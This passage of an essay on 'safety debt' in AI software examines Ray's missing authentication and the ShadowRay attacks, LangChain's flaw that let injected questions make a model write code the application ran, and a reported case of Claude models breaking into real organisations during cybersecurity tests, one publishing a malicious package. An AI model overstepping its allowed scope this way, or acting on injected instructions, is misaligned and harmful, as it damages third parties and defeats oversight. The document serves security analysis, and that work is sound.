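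In three forum threads, users asked for more security than Ray provided. In *Securing the Ray clusters*, a user who asked about plans for built-in authorization was told that there was "indeed no security or authorization capability" and probably no current plan for one, though feature requests were welcome. In *Add Protection to Ray Jobs/Client?*, Pisoni wanted to stop people from submitting jobs merely because they could open the dashboard, and learned that Ray did not support this. In *Security best practice for ray tune with on-premise cluster*, written when version 2.6 was recent, a user asked for a "safe-by-default" solution after finding that other machines could still connect even though he had told Ray to use a private address. The threads may not all predate the first attacks.

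In late 2023, security researchers reported five flaws in Ray, including the missing access check. Each received a number in CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a public list of known flaws. Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray, responded on 30 November in *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023). It had fixed four of them but did not consider the missing access check a vulnerability "or even a bug", because Ray exists to run code and users are supposed to keep strangers off the network. Anyscale had held back authentication for fear that users would trust that feature too much. Since others disagreed, the company would now add it "as a new feature in a future release".

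That promise is the clearest admission in the case because the maintainer accepted the work but postponed it. Four days later, Bishop Fox (2023), a security firm that had reported some of the flaws, noted that Ray still had no authentication.

Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised* describes the attacks. Attackers mined cryptocurrency on the servers, which also held database passwords and keys to company accounts. On some, an attacker could have altered a model during training. Oligo's estimate of almost a billion dollars is for the value of the machines' computing power, not the losses.

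Anyscale may have made its promise after the first harm had occurred. The earliest mining program Oligo noticed dates from 21 February 2024, nearly three months after Anyscale's post. But an internet address linked to that program had been accepting connections since 5 September 2023, and MITRE's *ShadowRay* entry dates the start of the campaign to that month.

Anyscale delivered the feature almost two years after promising it. *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (Saglam, 2025) announced on 21 November that Ray could now require a token, a shared secret, with every request. Three days earlier, *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) had reported a second attack campaign exploiting the same flaw. By then, more than 230,000 Ray servers were exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand during the first campaign, according to BeyondMachines' *Campaign dubbed ShadowRay 2.0 exploits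 unpatched Ray AI framework flaw*.

Even then, the gap was only partly closed. Saglam described the feature as "an opt-out", which suggests that it was on unless a user turned it off. In contrast, the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) entry *CVE-2025-34351* (2025) described authentication as off unless a user turned it on. NVD later rejected that entry because the setting did not count as a vulnerability under Anyscale's security model and an older entry already covered the issue. According to GitLab's advisory database, Anyscale plans to turn authentication on by default in a future release, so part of the work is still pending. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2271* (2026) adds that Ray, up to version 2.53.0, accepted some unauthenticated requests to delete jobs or shut down a service by default.

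The sources also differ on why Anyscale postponed the work. Oligo wrote that Anyscale recognised the missing feature as "a technical debt" and postponed it because it was complex and might break existing programs. Anyscale's post gives neither reason and does not mention debt. It describes a disagreement about who is responsible for security. A researcher would therefore record the missing feature as a shortcut if they relied on Oligo's summary, but as a design choice that the company later reconsidered if they read Anyscale's post.

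### LangChain and code written by a model

One component of LangChain, a framework for building LLM applications, answered maths questions by having a model write Python code and then running it. A user could include other instructions in the question, and the application might run whatever code the model wrote in response.

Users discussed the danger in public issues 814 and 1026, the second titled "Security concerns", before the flaw received a CVE number on 5 April 2023. The CVE record, reproduced in INCIBE's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023), cites both issues and a proposed patch.

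Consumer Reports' *Who's Verifying the Verifier* explains that the first patch stopped some of the attacks in the original report, but other developers pointed out that it still left ways to run commands. The project eventually replaced general Python code with a tool that only evaluates mathematical expressions. The vulnerability database Safety lists the fix in version 0.0.142. But a July 2023 blog post, *Impact of remote-code execution vulnerability in LangChain*, reported that there was still no official mitigation, and OpenCVE's *CVE-2023-29374* lists no vendor fix. A study that took its repair dates from a single database could therefore get them wrong.

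The same solution would not work for components that analyse data, because they need to run more than arithmetic. The usual remedy is a sandbox, but LangChain's *Add security notices on PAL and CPAL experimental chains*, a note on two related components, called sandboxing "a very hard problem" and left it to users.

Consumer Reports was testing a data-analysis component on its product ratings when it asked the firm Include Security to review the system. A vulnerability database advised upgrading to a version that supposedly fixed a known flaw. Include Security found three discussions of possible fixes, all closed by a bot without a resolution. It also found that a change described as deprecating the risky code had only moved it to an experimental directory, where an attacker could still exploit it. An automated search could easily have counted this work as done, because the issues were closed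 and the code was no longer in its old location.

The LangChain case does not show that a warning preceded harm, because there is no known incident to connect to the issues. An assessment added to the CVE record in February 2025 lists exploitation as "none", though attacks on private applications may go unreported.

### Whether a search would have found and ranked the notes

The table shows what a simple search could have used. None of these notes contains any of the four usual tags.

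| Note | Where it appeared | Contains a security word | What it acknowledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| "no security or authorization capability" | Ray forum | Yes | A gap, with no commitment to close it |
| "as a new feature in a future release" | Anyscale's blog | Only in the surrounding text | Postponed work |
| "Security concerns" | LangChain issue | Yes | A user's worry, until a maintainer accepts it |
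| "Patch LLMMathChain exec vulnerability" | LangChain pull request | Yes | A flaw that someone is trying to fix |

A search of code comments would have missed all four. A keyword search of LangChain's tracker would have found the last two, but debt researchers don't usually search places like Ray's forum and Anyscale's blog. A language model could probably recognise the Ray promise as an admission if given the post.

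One person could feasibly have ranked the LangChain issue. GitHub numbers a project's issues and pull requests in one sequence, so at most 1,025 others came before "Security concerns". Reading them all at a minute each would have taken about 17 hours. If the reader had asked whether each one described a way for a stranger to make the software run code, this issue would have ranked near the top. The same question would have worked for Ray.

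Predicting which of the two would lead to attacks is much harder. Both flaws have a severity score of 9.8 out of 10, yet only Ray's has known victims. Severity scores measure how bad an attack could be, while the number of victims also depends on how many people expose the software to the internet. Some information about that exposure was public. Oligo found that many ready-made setups for Ray could expose the dashboard by default, so a reviewer who read those files alongside the forum would have had more reason for concern.

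Official vulnerability records could have led teams to give the flaw in Ray a lower priority. NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* still marks it as disputed, and Oligo reports that many scanning tools ignore disputed entries. A team that relied on its scanner might therefore have learned less about the flaw than one that read the forum.

### A failure with no public note

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models were supposed to attack fictional targets in an environment run by a partner, Irregular. They were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. In one test a model published a malicious software package that was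 installed on 15 real systems.

Neither company knew about the open connection until Anthropic reviewed its records that month, prompted by a disclosure from OpenAI. The two victims Anthropic could reach had not noticed the break-ins. In September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) added a fourth incident, from January, which had gone undetected for about seven months.

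Searching for admissions could not have found this misconfiguration, even in the companies' private trackers, because nobody knew about it. But an employee may have already proposed the safeguards that Anthropic wrote could have helped, which were checking the connections beforehand and monitoring the tests in real time. It is also possible that nobody had thought of them. Outsiders can't tell, because the relevant code and discussions are private.

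Anthropic had a backlog of known problems in a related area, the environments used to train models. Its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by spring 2026, Anthropic's staff could not keep up with flaws in these environments. The company froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments. It suspects that flaws it failed to remove contributed to the incidents, though it has found no definitive cause. The post appeared on 31 August, a month after the first incident report.

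Anthropic's earlier system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, had given some warning about the models themselves by describing milder cases of reckless behaviour and biased reasoning. But a reader could not have inferred from them that a test environment was connected to the internet.

Anthropic found the incidents by searching records of what the models did. Its first review covered 141,006 test runs and missed some that also had internet access. It later searched about 481 million transcripts, using an initial filter to select 9.2 million for Claude to review. This search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. Such a search can reveal a gap that no developer has noticed, but it requires access to the transcripts. Anthropic has agreed to give METR, an independent evaluation organisation, access to transcripts and employees, so METR's investigation may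 show whether anyone had raised the problem internally.

### What cases chosen after a failure cannot show

Someone who studies Ray today knows that the missing access check mattered, so they know which words to search for and can keep looking through forums, old documentation and blog posts until they find something. Few people would search as hard in a project where nothing went wrong. At the time, the request for access control was one of many. The person who answered Pisoni mentioned in the same reply that Ray also had no usage limits for individual users.

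Looking only at attacked projects can make public notes about weaknesses seem to predict attacks when they don't. In an invented example, 2,000 of 2,500 projects have such a note, and 10 projects are attacked, including 8 with a note. The attack rate is 0.4% both for projects with a note (8 of 2,000) and for those without one (2 of 500), so a note doesn't help identify which projects are at greater risk.

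To find out how many notes are never followed by a failure, researchers would have to start with the notes instead of the failures. They could choose a past date, such as 1 January 2024, and search a fixed set of sources for every earlier note about a known flaw that could let a stranger run code or use a system without permission. They would pair each project that has such a note with one that has none but is similar in abilities, age, number of users and exposure to the internet. People who see only material from before the chosen date would then rank the notes by urgency, and the researchers would check what happened to both groups of projects in the two years after it.

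The advisories that Shifat and colleagues collected suggest there are enough comparable flaws to begin studying them. Code injection, the type of weakness in the LangChain case, was the most common, with 24 occurrences in 295 advisories. Missing authentication, as in Ray, was prominent among the 100 they read closely. Researchers should count confirmed flaws and actual attacks separately, since LangChain would count only as a confirmed flaw.

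Suppose a study follows 1,000 pairs of projects, where one project in each pair has a note and the other does not. In 20 pairs only the project with a note is attacked, in 10 only the other project is, and in 2 both are. Then 22 notes are followed by an attack and 978 are not. The pairs with one attack give an odds ratio of 20/10, or 2, so the odds of an attack are roughly twice as high for projects with a note. With so few attacks, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.3, so the difference could be due to chance. Three times as many pairs with the same pattern would narrow the interval to between 1.3 and 3.1. Even then, some attackers might have found their targets by reading the notes.

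The same data would show whether anyone could have picked out the dangerous notes in advance. A random ranking would put about one of the 22 notes followed by an attack in the top 50. If the actual ranking put ten there, a team with time for only 50 problems could have fixed nearly half of the weaknesses before the attacks.

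## Whether safety can be treated as a debt

Oligo Security called Ray's missing access check a technical debt, while Anyscale described it as a choice about who is responsible for security. A team that treats a missing safeguard as a debt can list it, estimate the work and schedule it for later, as many teams already do with messy code. Some researchers want AI developers to manage safety this way. The main difficulty is that people may be harmed before the team does the work.

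### Two definitions of safety debt

Cleland-Huang and Vierhauser introduced the term in *Discovering, Analyzing, and Managing Safety Stories in Agile Projects* (2018), while building Dronology, a system that controls drones for emergency services. Their team worked in sprints, short development periods that each end with a working version. The team recorded what the software should do in "system stories" and what would keep it from hurting anyone in "safety stories".

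One system story called for Dronology to fly up to 50 drones at once. It depended on a safety story that required the drones to stay at least three metres apart. The team got several drones flying together in early sprints, but reliable collision avoidance took repeated prototyping. The team temporarily banned overlapping flight routes so that it could continue its field tests.

Cleland-Huang and Vierhauser called the unfinished work "safety debt". They defined it as "unfulfilled safety obligations caused by prioritization decisions" that allow a working release before the system meets its safety requirements. The team left the work unfinished but removed much of the danger by restricting how the drones flew.

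In another case the team avoided the debt. Rescuers wanted to launch drones from a boat, but a drone that returned to its launch point might land in the water or on a person. The team allowed launches from the boat and had the drones land on the river bank. Because no drone would attempt to land on the boat, the team had postponed a feature rather than a safeguard.

Wallich and Douglas (2026), in *Position: We Must Proactively Address AI Safety Debt*, apply the idea to the most advanced AI systems. They define safety debt as the cost of closing the gaps between the safety approach a system has and the one it needs. They tie these gaps to safety claims, such as "this chatbot does not give instructions for self-harm".

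Under the Dronology definition, somebody decided to put the work off and so could have written it down. For Wallich and Douglas, a gap can also open without such a decision, when a model becomes more capable or people start using it in a new way.

Wallich and Douglas split the debt into principal, interest and exposure. The first two are also standard terms for ordinary technical debt. *Reframing Technical Debt* (Avgeriou, Ozkaya and colleagues, 2025) defines principal as the effort a better solution would take now, and interest as the added burden of working with the shortcut, such as slower development. Exposure is the harm that could happen while the gap is open.

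Exposure needs its own estimate. For example, a chatbot might lack a filter that would take two weeks to write, and one conversation in 100,000 might produce a dangerous reply. With 1,000 conversations a day, that would be about one dangerous reply every 100 days, and with a million, about ten a day. The filter would still take two weeks to write, and its absence might not have slowed the developers at all.

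### Fairness debt and ethical debt

In *Software Fairness Debt*, De Souza Santos, Freire and Fronchetti (2024) reviewed 39 studies of bias in software and proposed "fairness debt" as a companion to technical debt. A team incurs it by making a choice that helps in the short term but makes later changes harder and harms people through unfair results.

*Preliminary Insights on Industry Practices for Addressing Fairness Debt* (de Souza Santos, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 22 professionals on four AI projects. One interviewee recalled learning the importance of diversity "when our model only recognized actions performed by white people". The debt metaphor fits this example fairly well because the team could measure the gap and could probably fix it with more varied training data.

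The debt metaphor fits less well after a system has affected people. A bank that retrains a biased credit model does not automatically help the applicants it has already turned down. *Bias Smells in AI Software Development* (De Souza Santos, Magalhães and Spinola, 2026) notes that repaying fairness debt may require policymakers and the affected communities, while a software team can often handle technical debt alone.

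*Bias Smells* also lists six warning signs, drawn from 25 professionals at one company: oversimplified context, unbalanced data, inadequate metrics, makeshift testing, developers' lack of awareness of diversity, and teams whose members are too alike. A repository search might find notes about the data, metrics or tests, but it is unlikely to find comments about team members' similar backgrounds. The two studies also appear to cover the same four projects, so their evidence is narrower than that of two independent studies.

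Ethical debt is a broader concept, which Fiesler (2022), a researcher in technology ethics, defines as "the implied cost of not considering social/ethical implications or harms now", on the assumption that you can fix the harms once you discover them. Fiesler credits the idea to a 2020 article written with Natalie Garrett. In a later essay, which the World Economic Forum published as *As AI develops rapidly, what is the future ethical cost?* (2023), Fiesler argues that thinking ahead about what might go wrong is the only way to reduce ethical debt. Much ethical debt would leave no written admission, because people don't record harms they haven't considered.

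### What the review of 60 studies adds

In *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems*, Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues asked which known types of technical debt in AI systems could cause safety or security problems. Their searches returned 1,351 papers, of which they kept 60. From those 60, they identified 31 types of debt and linked them to 6 safety concerns and 12 security concerns.

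Data debt, such as unreliable or untracked training data, appeared in 45% of the studies. Glue code (improvised code that connects separate components) appeared in 30%, test debt in 28% and ethical debt in 10%. These percentages show how often researchers write about each problem, not how often real projects have it.

Tukur and colleagues linked three types of debt to each of the six safety concerns: explainability, robustness, transparency, fairness, attacks on the model or its training data, and inputs unlike those the model learned from. Some types are linked to more than one concern, so the links cover 13 of the 31 types. One type, "overly simplified metrics", is linked to three concerns, although only three of the 60 studies mention it.

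It is hard to explain why requirement debt, which means unclear or incomplete requirements, is not linked to any safety concern. The example given for it is a healthcare model that developers trained for overall accuracy before learning that patient safety depended on missing as few cases as possible. An agent that deletes a user's files also does not fit any of the six concerns well.

The researchers drew these links from their reading of the literature and did not count how often each type of debt had led to harm. A team can use the mapping to trace a known safety problem back to a likely engineering cause, but not to work out which of its debts is the most dangerous.

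### What goes on a debt card

Wallich and Douglas propose that AI developers keep a safety debt register of "debt cards". Each card connects a safety claim, the evidence for it and the organisation's decision about the gap. Suppose a team wants to open a chatbot to the public, but nothing stops it from giving instructions for self-harm. An invented card for this case follows.

The safety claim is that the chatbot does not give users such instructions. The team should word this claim precisely enough that a test could prove it false.

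The team lists its test results under evidence, with the date and model version. If it tested one model in March and switched to another in June, the old results may no longer support the claim. Wallich and Douglas want developers to assess in advance how their evidence will weaken over time.

The principal is the two weeks of work needed to build and test a filter, or a range if the team is unsure. The interest is the extra work the delay causes, for example because other products come to rely on the unfiltered replies. For exposure, the team estimates how many people use the chatbot, which of them could get hurt and how badly.

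The next entry is whether the team could contain the harm. Wallich and Douglas count harm as containable only if

time until harm > time to detect the problem + time to respond.

Suppose a faulty agent wastes $100 an hour on rented computers, and the company can absorb a loss of $5,000. The company then has 50 hours before the loss becomes serious. If an alert arrives within an hour and shutting the agent down takes another hour, the company can contain the harm.

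An accident in the Dronology project shows the opposite case. During a test, an operator took manual control of a drone while the handset's throttle was all the way down, and the drone fell 30 metres and broke. An object in free fall covers that distance in about 2.5 seconds, so an operator who needed one second to notice the problem and two to correct it would have been too late.

The chatbot would also fail the test if the team reviewed conversations only once a day, because a user could act on a dangerous reply within minutes. Teams can easily underestimate how long detection takes, and one of Anthropic's break-ins went unnoticed for about seven months.

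Finally, the card records who accepted the gap, any restrictions that apply until the team closes it, and a date for reconsidering the decision. A manager can then compare cards from different teams to find risks that no single team may have noticed. For example, if three products depend on the same untested moderation service, one failure could affect all three.

Riquet (2024) proposes a shorter format called a debt story, which has had a first trial in industry. A debt story records a person's role, the social or technical context, and how the debt affects that person's tasks. A tester might write, "As the person who approves releases, I can't check the chatbot's refusals because we have no test set." The format is quick to write and helps colleagues understand the problem, but it describes the effect on the people building the software, not on its users.

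### How much of a card a comment can fill

Now suppose the only record of the gap is the comment "TODO: block self-harm instructions".

| Part of the card | What the comment provides | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Safety claim | A rough idea of what the chatbot should not do | Which users, languages and kinds of request the claim covers |
| Evidence | A sign that the safeguard was missing when the developer wrote the note | Tests of how often the model gives such instructions |
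| Principal | Nothing | The time and skills needed |
| Interest | Nothing | Whether waiting makes the work harder |
| Exposure | The type of harm | The number of users and how vulnerable they are |
| Containability | Nothing | How quickly harm could happen, and how quickly the team would notice and respond |
| Decision | Nothing | Who accepted the gap, on what conditions and until when |

The version history would also show the author and date, and an issue might record the decision. A developer who read the surrounding code could estimate the principal, but an outsider would rarely know how many people use the chatbot.

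The blank decision entry matters most. "TODO" suggests that a developer expected someone to do the work, but the developer may have had no authority to release the chatbot before the work was done. Searching for TODOs could therefore help a team start a card, but the team would still have to find out whether anybody had accepted the risk.

### Objections to the technical debt metaphor itself

Some researchers find the debt metaphor overused even for ordinary software. Schmid (2013) argued in *On the limits of the technical debt metaphor* that it attracts attention and makes the subject easier to discuss, but can sidetrack research when people push it too far. According to *Teaching Theorizing in Software Engineering Research* (2024), Kruchten and colleagues complained that people could label any problem in software development a kind of debt.

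Avgeriou and colleagues limit technical debt to effects on "internal system qualities", mainly how easily developers can maintain and extend the software. Harm to a chatbot's users therefore falls outside their definition. They also list security vulnerabilities separately from technical debt when they discuss what a team must prioritise.

*A Practical Guide to Establishing Technical Debt Management* (2026) points out that technical debt is a problem only if you plan to change the affected part of the system. A confusing function that nobody edits does almost no harm, whereas a missing filter can hurt someone every day even if nobody changes the code again.

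The definition of technical debt in *Towards the Definition of Enterprise Architecture Debts* (2019) would exclude many safety admissions for a different reason. It describes technical debt as invisible, and excludes visible work such as adding features and repairing defects. Someone who followed this definition would treat the missing filter as an unbuilt feature and put it on the ordinary backlog.

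These objections show that safety debt differs from technical debt in more than its subject. Wallich and Douglas define it as a separate concept, which the objections don't rule out. Its usefulness depends on how well borrowing and repayment describe a missing safeguard.

### Where safety differs from a loan

Messy code usually causes problems later for the team that wrote it, but the harm from deferred safety work often falls on people who never agreed to the delay. Fiesler makes this point about ethical debt in *AI has social consequences, but who pays the price?*, and Wallich and Douglas make it about safety debt.

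A company can profit from a harmful delay if it pays for only part of the harm. Suppose it saves $50,000 by postponing a filter, and the delay causes an expected $200,000 of harm to users. If the company expects to pay a tenth of that in compensation, it gains $30,000, while the company and its users together lose $150,000. Naming the people at risk on a card doesn't give them a say in the decision.

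Making companies liable for more of the harm they cause would somewhat increase their incentive to invest in safety. An article in Lawfare argues that leading AI firms underinvest in safety partly because they can't pay damages larger than their assets, which is known as the "judgment-proof problem". It proposes that these firms share residual liability. The article also attributes underinvestment to competition, which a debt register would not address.

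A borrower normally knows how to repay a loan, but closing a safety gap may require research that nobody has completed. For example, a team may want to guarantee that no wording of a request can make its chatbot give dangerous instructions. It can't promise this by a certain date, however much money it sets aside. Wallich and Douglas also recognise this problem. A team can reduce the exposure while the research continues, as the Dronology team did with its rule about routes, but a company whose product depends on open access may be unwilling to restrict it.

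The amount owed may also be unknown, but a financial comparison is still possible, because someone who guarantees a friend's loan doesn't know how much they will have to pay. Avgeriou and colleagues allow for this by including "contingent" liabilities, which depend on future events. A team can similarly put a range for the amount on its card.

A safety gap can't be treated as a debt if the team doesn't know it exists. In *Misusing the Metaphor* (2017), Allspaw asks, "can you have technical debt without knowing you have it?" and argues that engineers had begun to use the term for problems that nobody could have recognised when writing the code. Such problems needed another name, and "dark debt" emerged from a report by the SNAFUcatchers consortium, which studies how people keep complex software running.

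According to a report quoted in *Dark debt* (Cook, 2018), dark debt comes from unforeseen interactions between parts of a system, so examining each part separately won't reveal it. The first sign of it is usually a failure. Calling it a debt may remind people that unknown problems exist, but they can't list those problems in a register.

Repayment also works differently, because paying off a loan settles the obligation, while writing the missing filter only prevents future harm and does nothing for a person the chatbot has already hurt. A company can budget for the developer time lost to messy code, but it can't do the same for a death, even though technical debt arguably has the same limitation in that fixing the code doesn't give developers that time back. The containability test helps here because it identifies the gaps where the team would have no chance to step in.

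Attackers further weaken the comparison with debt. A loan grows at an agreed rate, but the danger from a safety gap can jump overnight if someone publishes a way to exploit it. Wallich and Douglas warn that AI systems may also exploit gaps. An accidental internet connection in a test environment matters little if the model inside can't use it, but it matters much more once a team installs a model that can break into other systems. The team should therefore review its cards whenever it changes the model, even if the rest of the code stays the same. It should also keep the details of open gaps private.

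Lastly, the word "debt" can make a serious danger sound like a normal business decision. Avgeriou and colleagues note that taking on technical debt is sometimes worthwhile, for example to meet an important deadline. Competing companies can easily reason the same way about safety. Fiesler cites a New York Times report that a Microsoft executive, writing about generative AI, said it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry now about things the company could fix later.

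Wallich and Douglas accept most of these differences and still hold that taking on some safety debt is rational. They have a point, because no system has every safeguard that could help, and a developer who waited for one that did would never release anything. If a team has to leave some gaps, it is better to record them and decide openly which to accept.

However, a register does not itself limit what a team may accept. A manager could use the same process to approve a card for a gap that might kill someone and a card for a minor one. The debt metaphor helps teams plan repairs, but they need a separate rule for deciding whether to release a product.

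### Hazard logs, risk registers and release conditions

Engineers have older tools for this, each suited to a different job. A team could record the chatbot's missing filter in each of them.

| Record | Possible entry | When it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard log | A person in crisis receives instructions for self-harm because no filter exists or the filter fails | The team needs to work out what could go wrong, including with safeguards it has already built |
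| Risk register | The estimated likelihood and severity of this harm, and the person responsible | Managers need to compare very different dangers, including some with no known fix |
| Debt register | The filter is missing, would take two weeks to build, and only staff can use the chatbot until then | The team knows the remedy and can limit the harm while it waits |
| Release condition | No public access until the filter passes its tests | The harm would be serious and the team could not contain it |

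A hazard log starts from a possible accident, so people can add entries before they know which safeguard is missing. In one entry from the Dronology project, inaccurate position readings cause two drones to get too close without anyone noticing, collide and fall on bystanders. The team rated this hazard "critical". When the team prepared the system for river rescues, six people listed 66 possible hazards in about two and a half hours.

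*Agile Safety Analysis* (2016) suggests a similar exercise, in which a team goes through its planned features with a general list of hazards and asks how each part could fail and what would happen as a result. For an AI project with few written admissions of deferred safety work, this is a better place to start than a debt register.

A risk register is often easier to explain to managers than a debt. In a talk reported by RedMonk (2017), Janelle Klein argued that managers care more about risk than about interest payments. "This could give dangerous advice to ten people a day" is clearer than "we have safety debt". A register also suits dangers that the team can't remove, such as a supplier changing its model without notice. *Ethical Risk for AI* (Douglas et al., 2025) describes ethical risk through the relationships between developers, users and the people an AI system affects. That approach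 would help a team notice harm to outsiders that a list of technical and legal risks might leave out.

Companies can use debt and risk records together. SAFECode's *Practical Security Stories and Security Tasks for Agile Development Environments* (2012) has one section on using "security debt" to prioritise work and another on accepting residual risk, the risk that remains after the work. Keeping the two separate makes sense because a developer who can decide which task to do next may not have the authority to accept a risk on users' behalf.

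A release condition is the strictest of the four because it requires safety work to be done before release, rather than promised for later. At the end of each sprint, the Dronology team checked whether every feature had all of its safety stories in place and tested. A "safety master" led the check and had final responsibility for safety decisions about releases. Cleland-Huang and Vierhauser created this role so that deadlines would not push safety aside. By their standard, a release that includes a feature without all of its safety stories "cannot be safe", although the team could still test it under extra restrictions.

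Those restrictions need the same care as the missing safeguard. If someone allows overlapping flight routes for a new mission before collision avoidance works, the original danger returns. The team should link each restriction to the unfinished work, so that anyone removing one sees the other.
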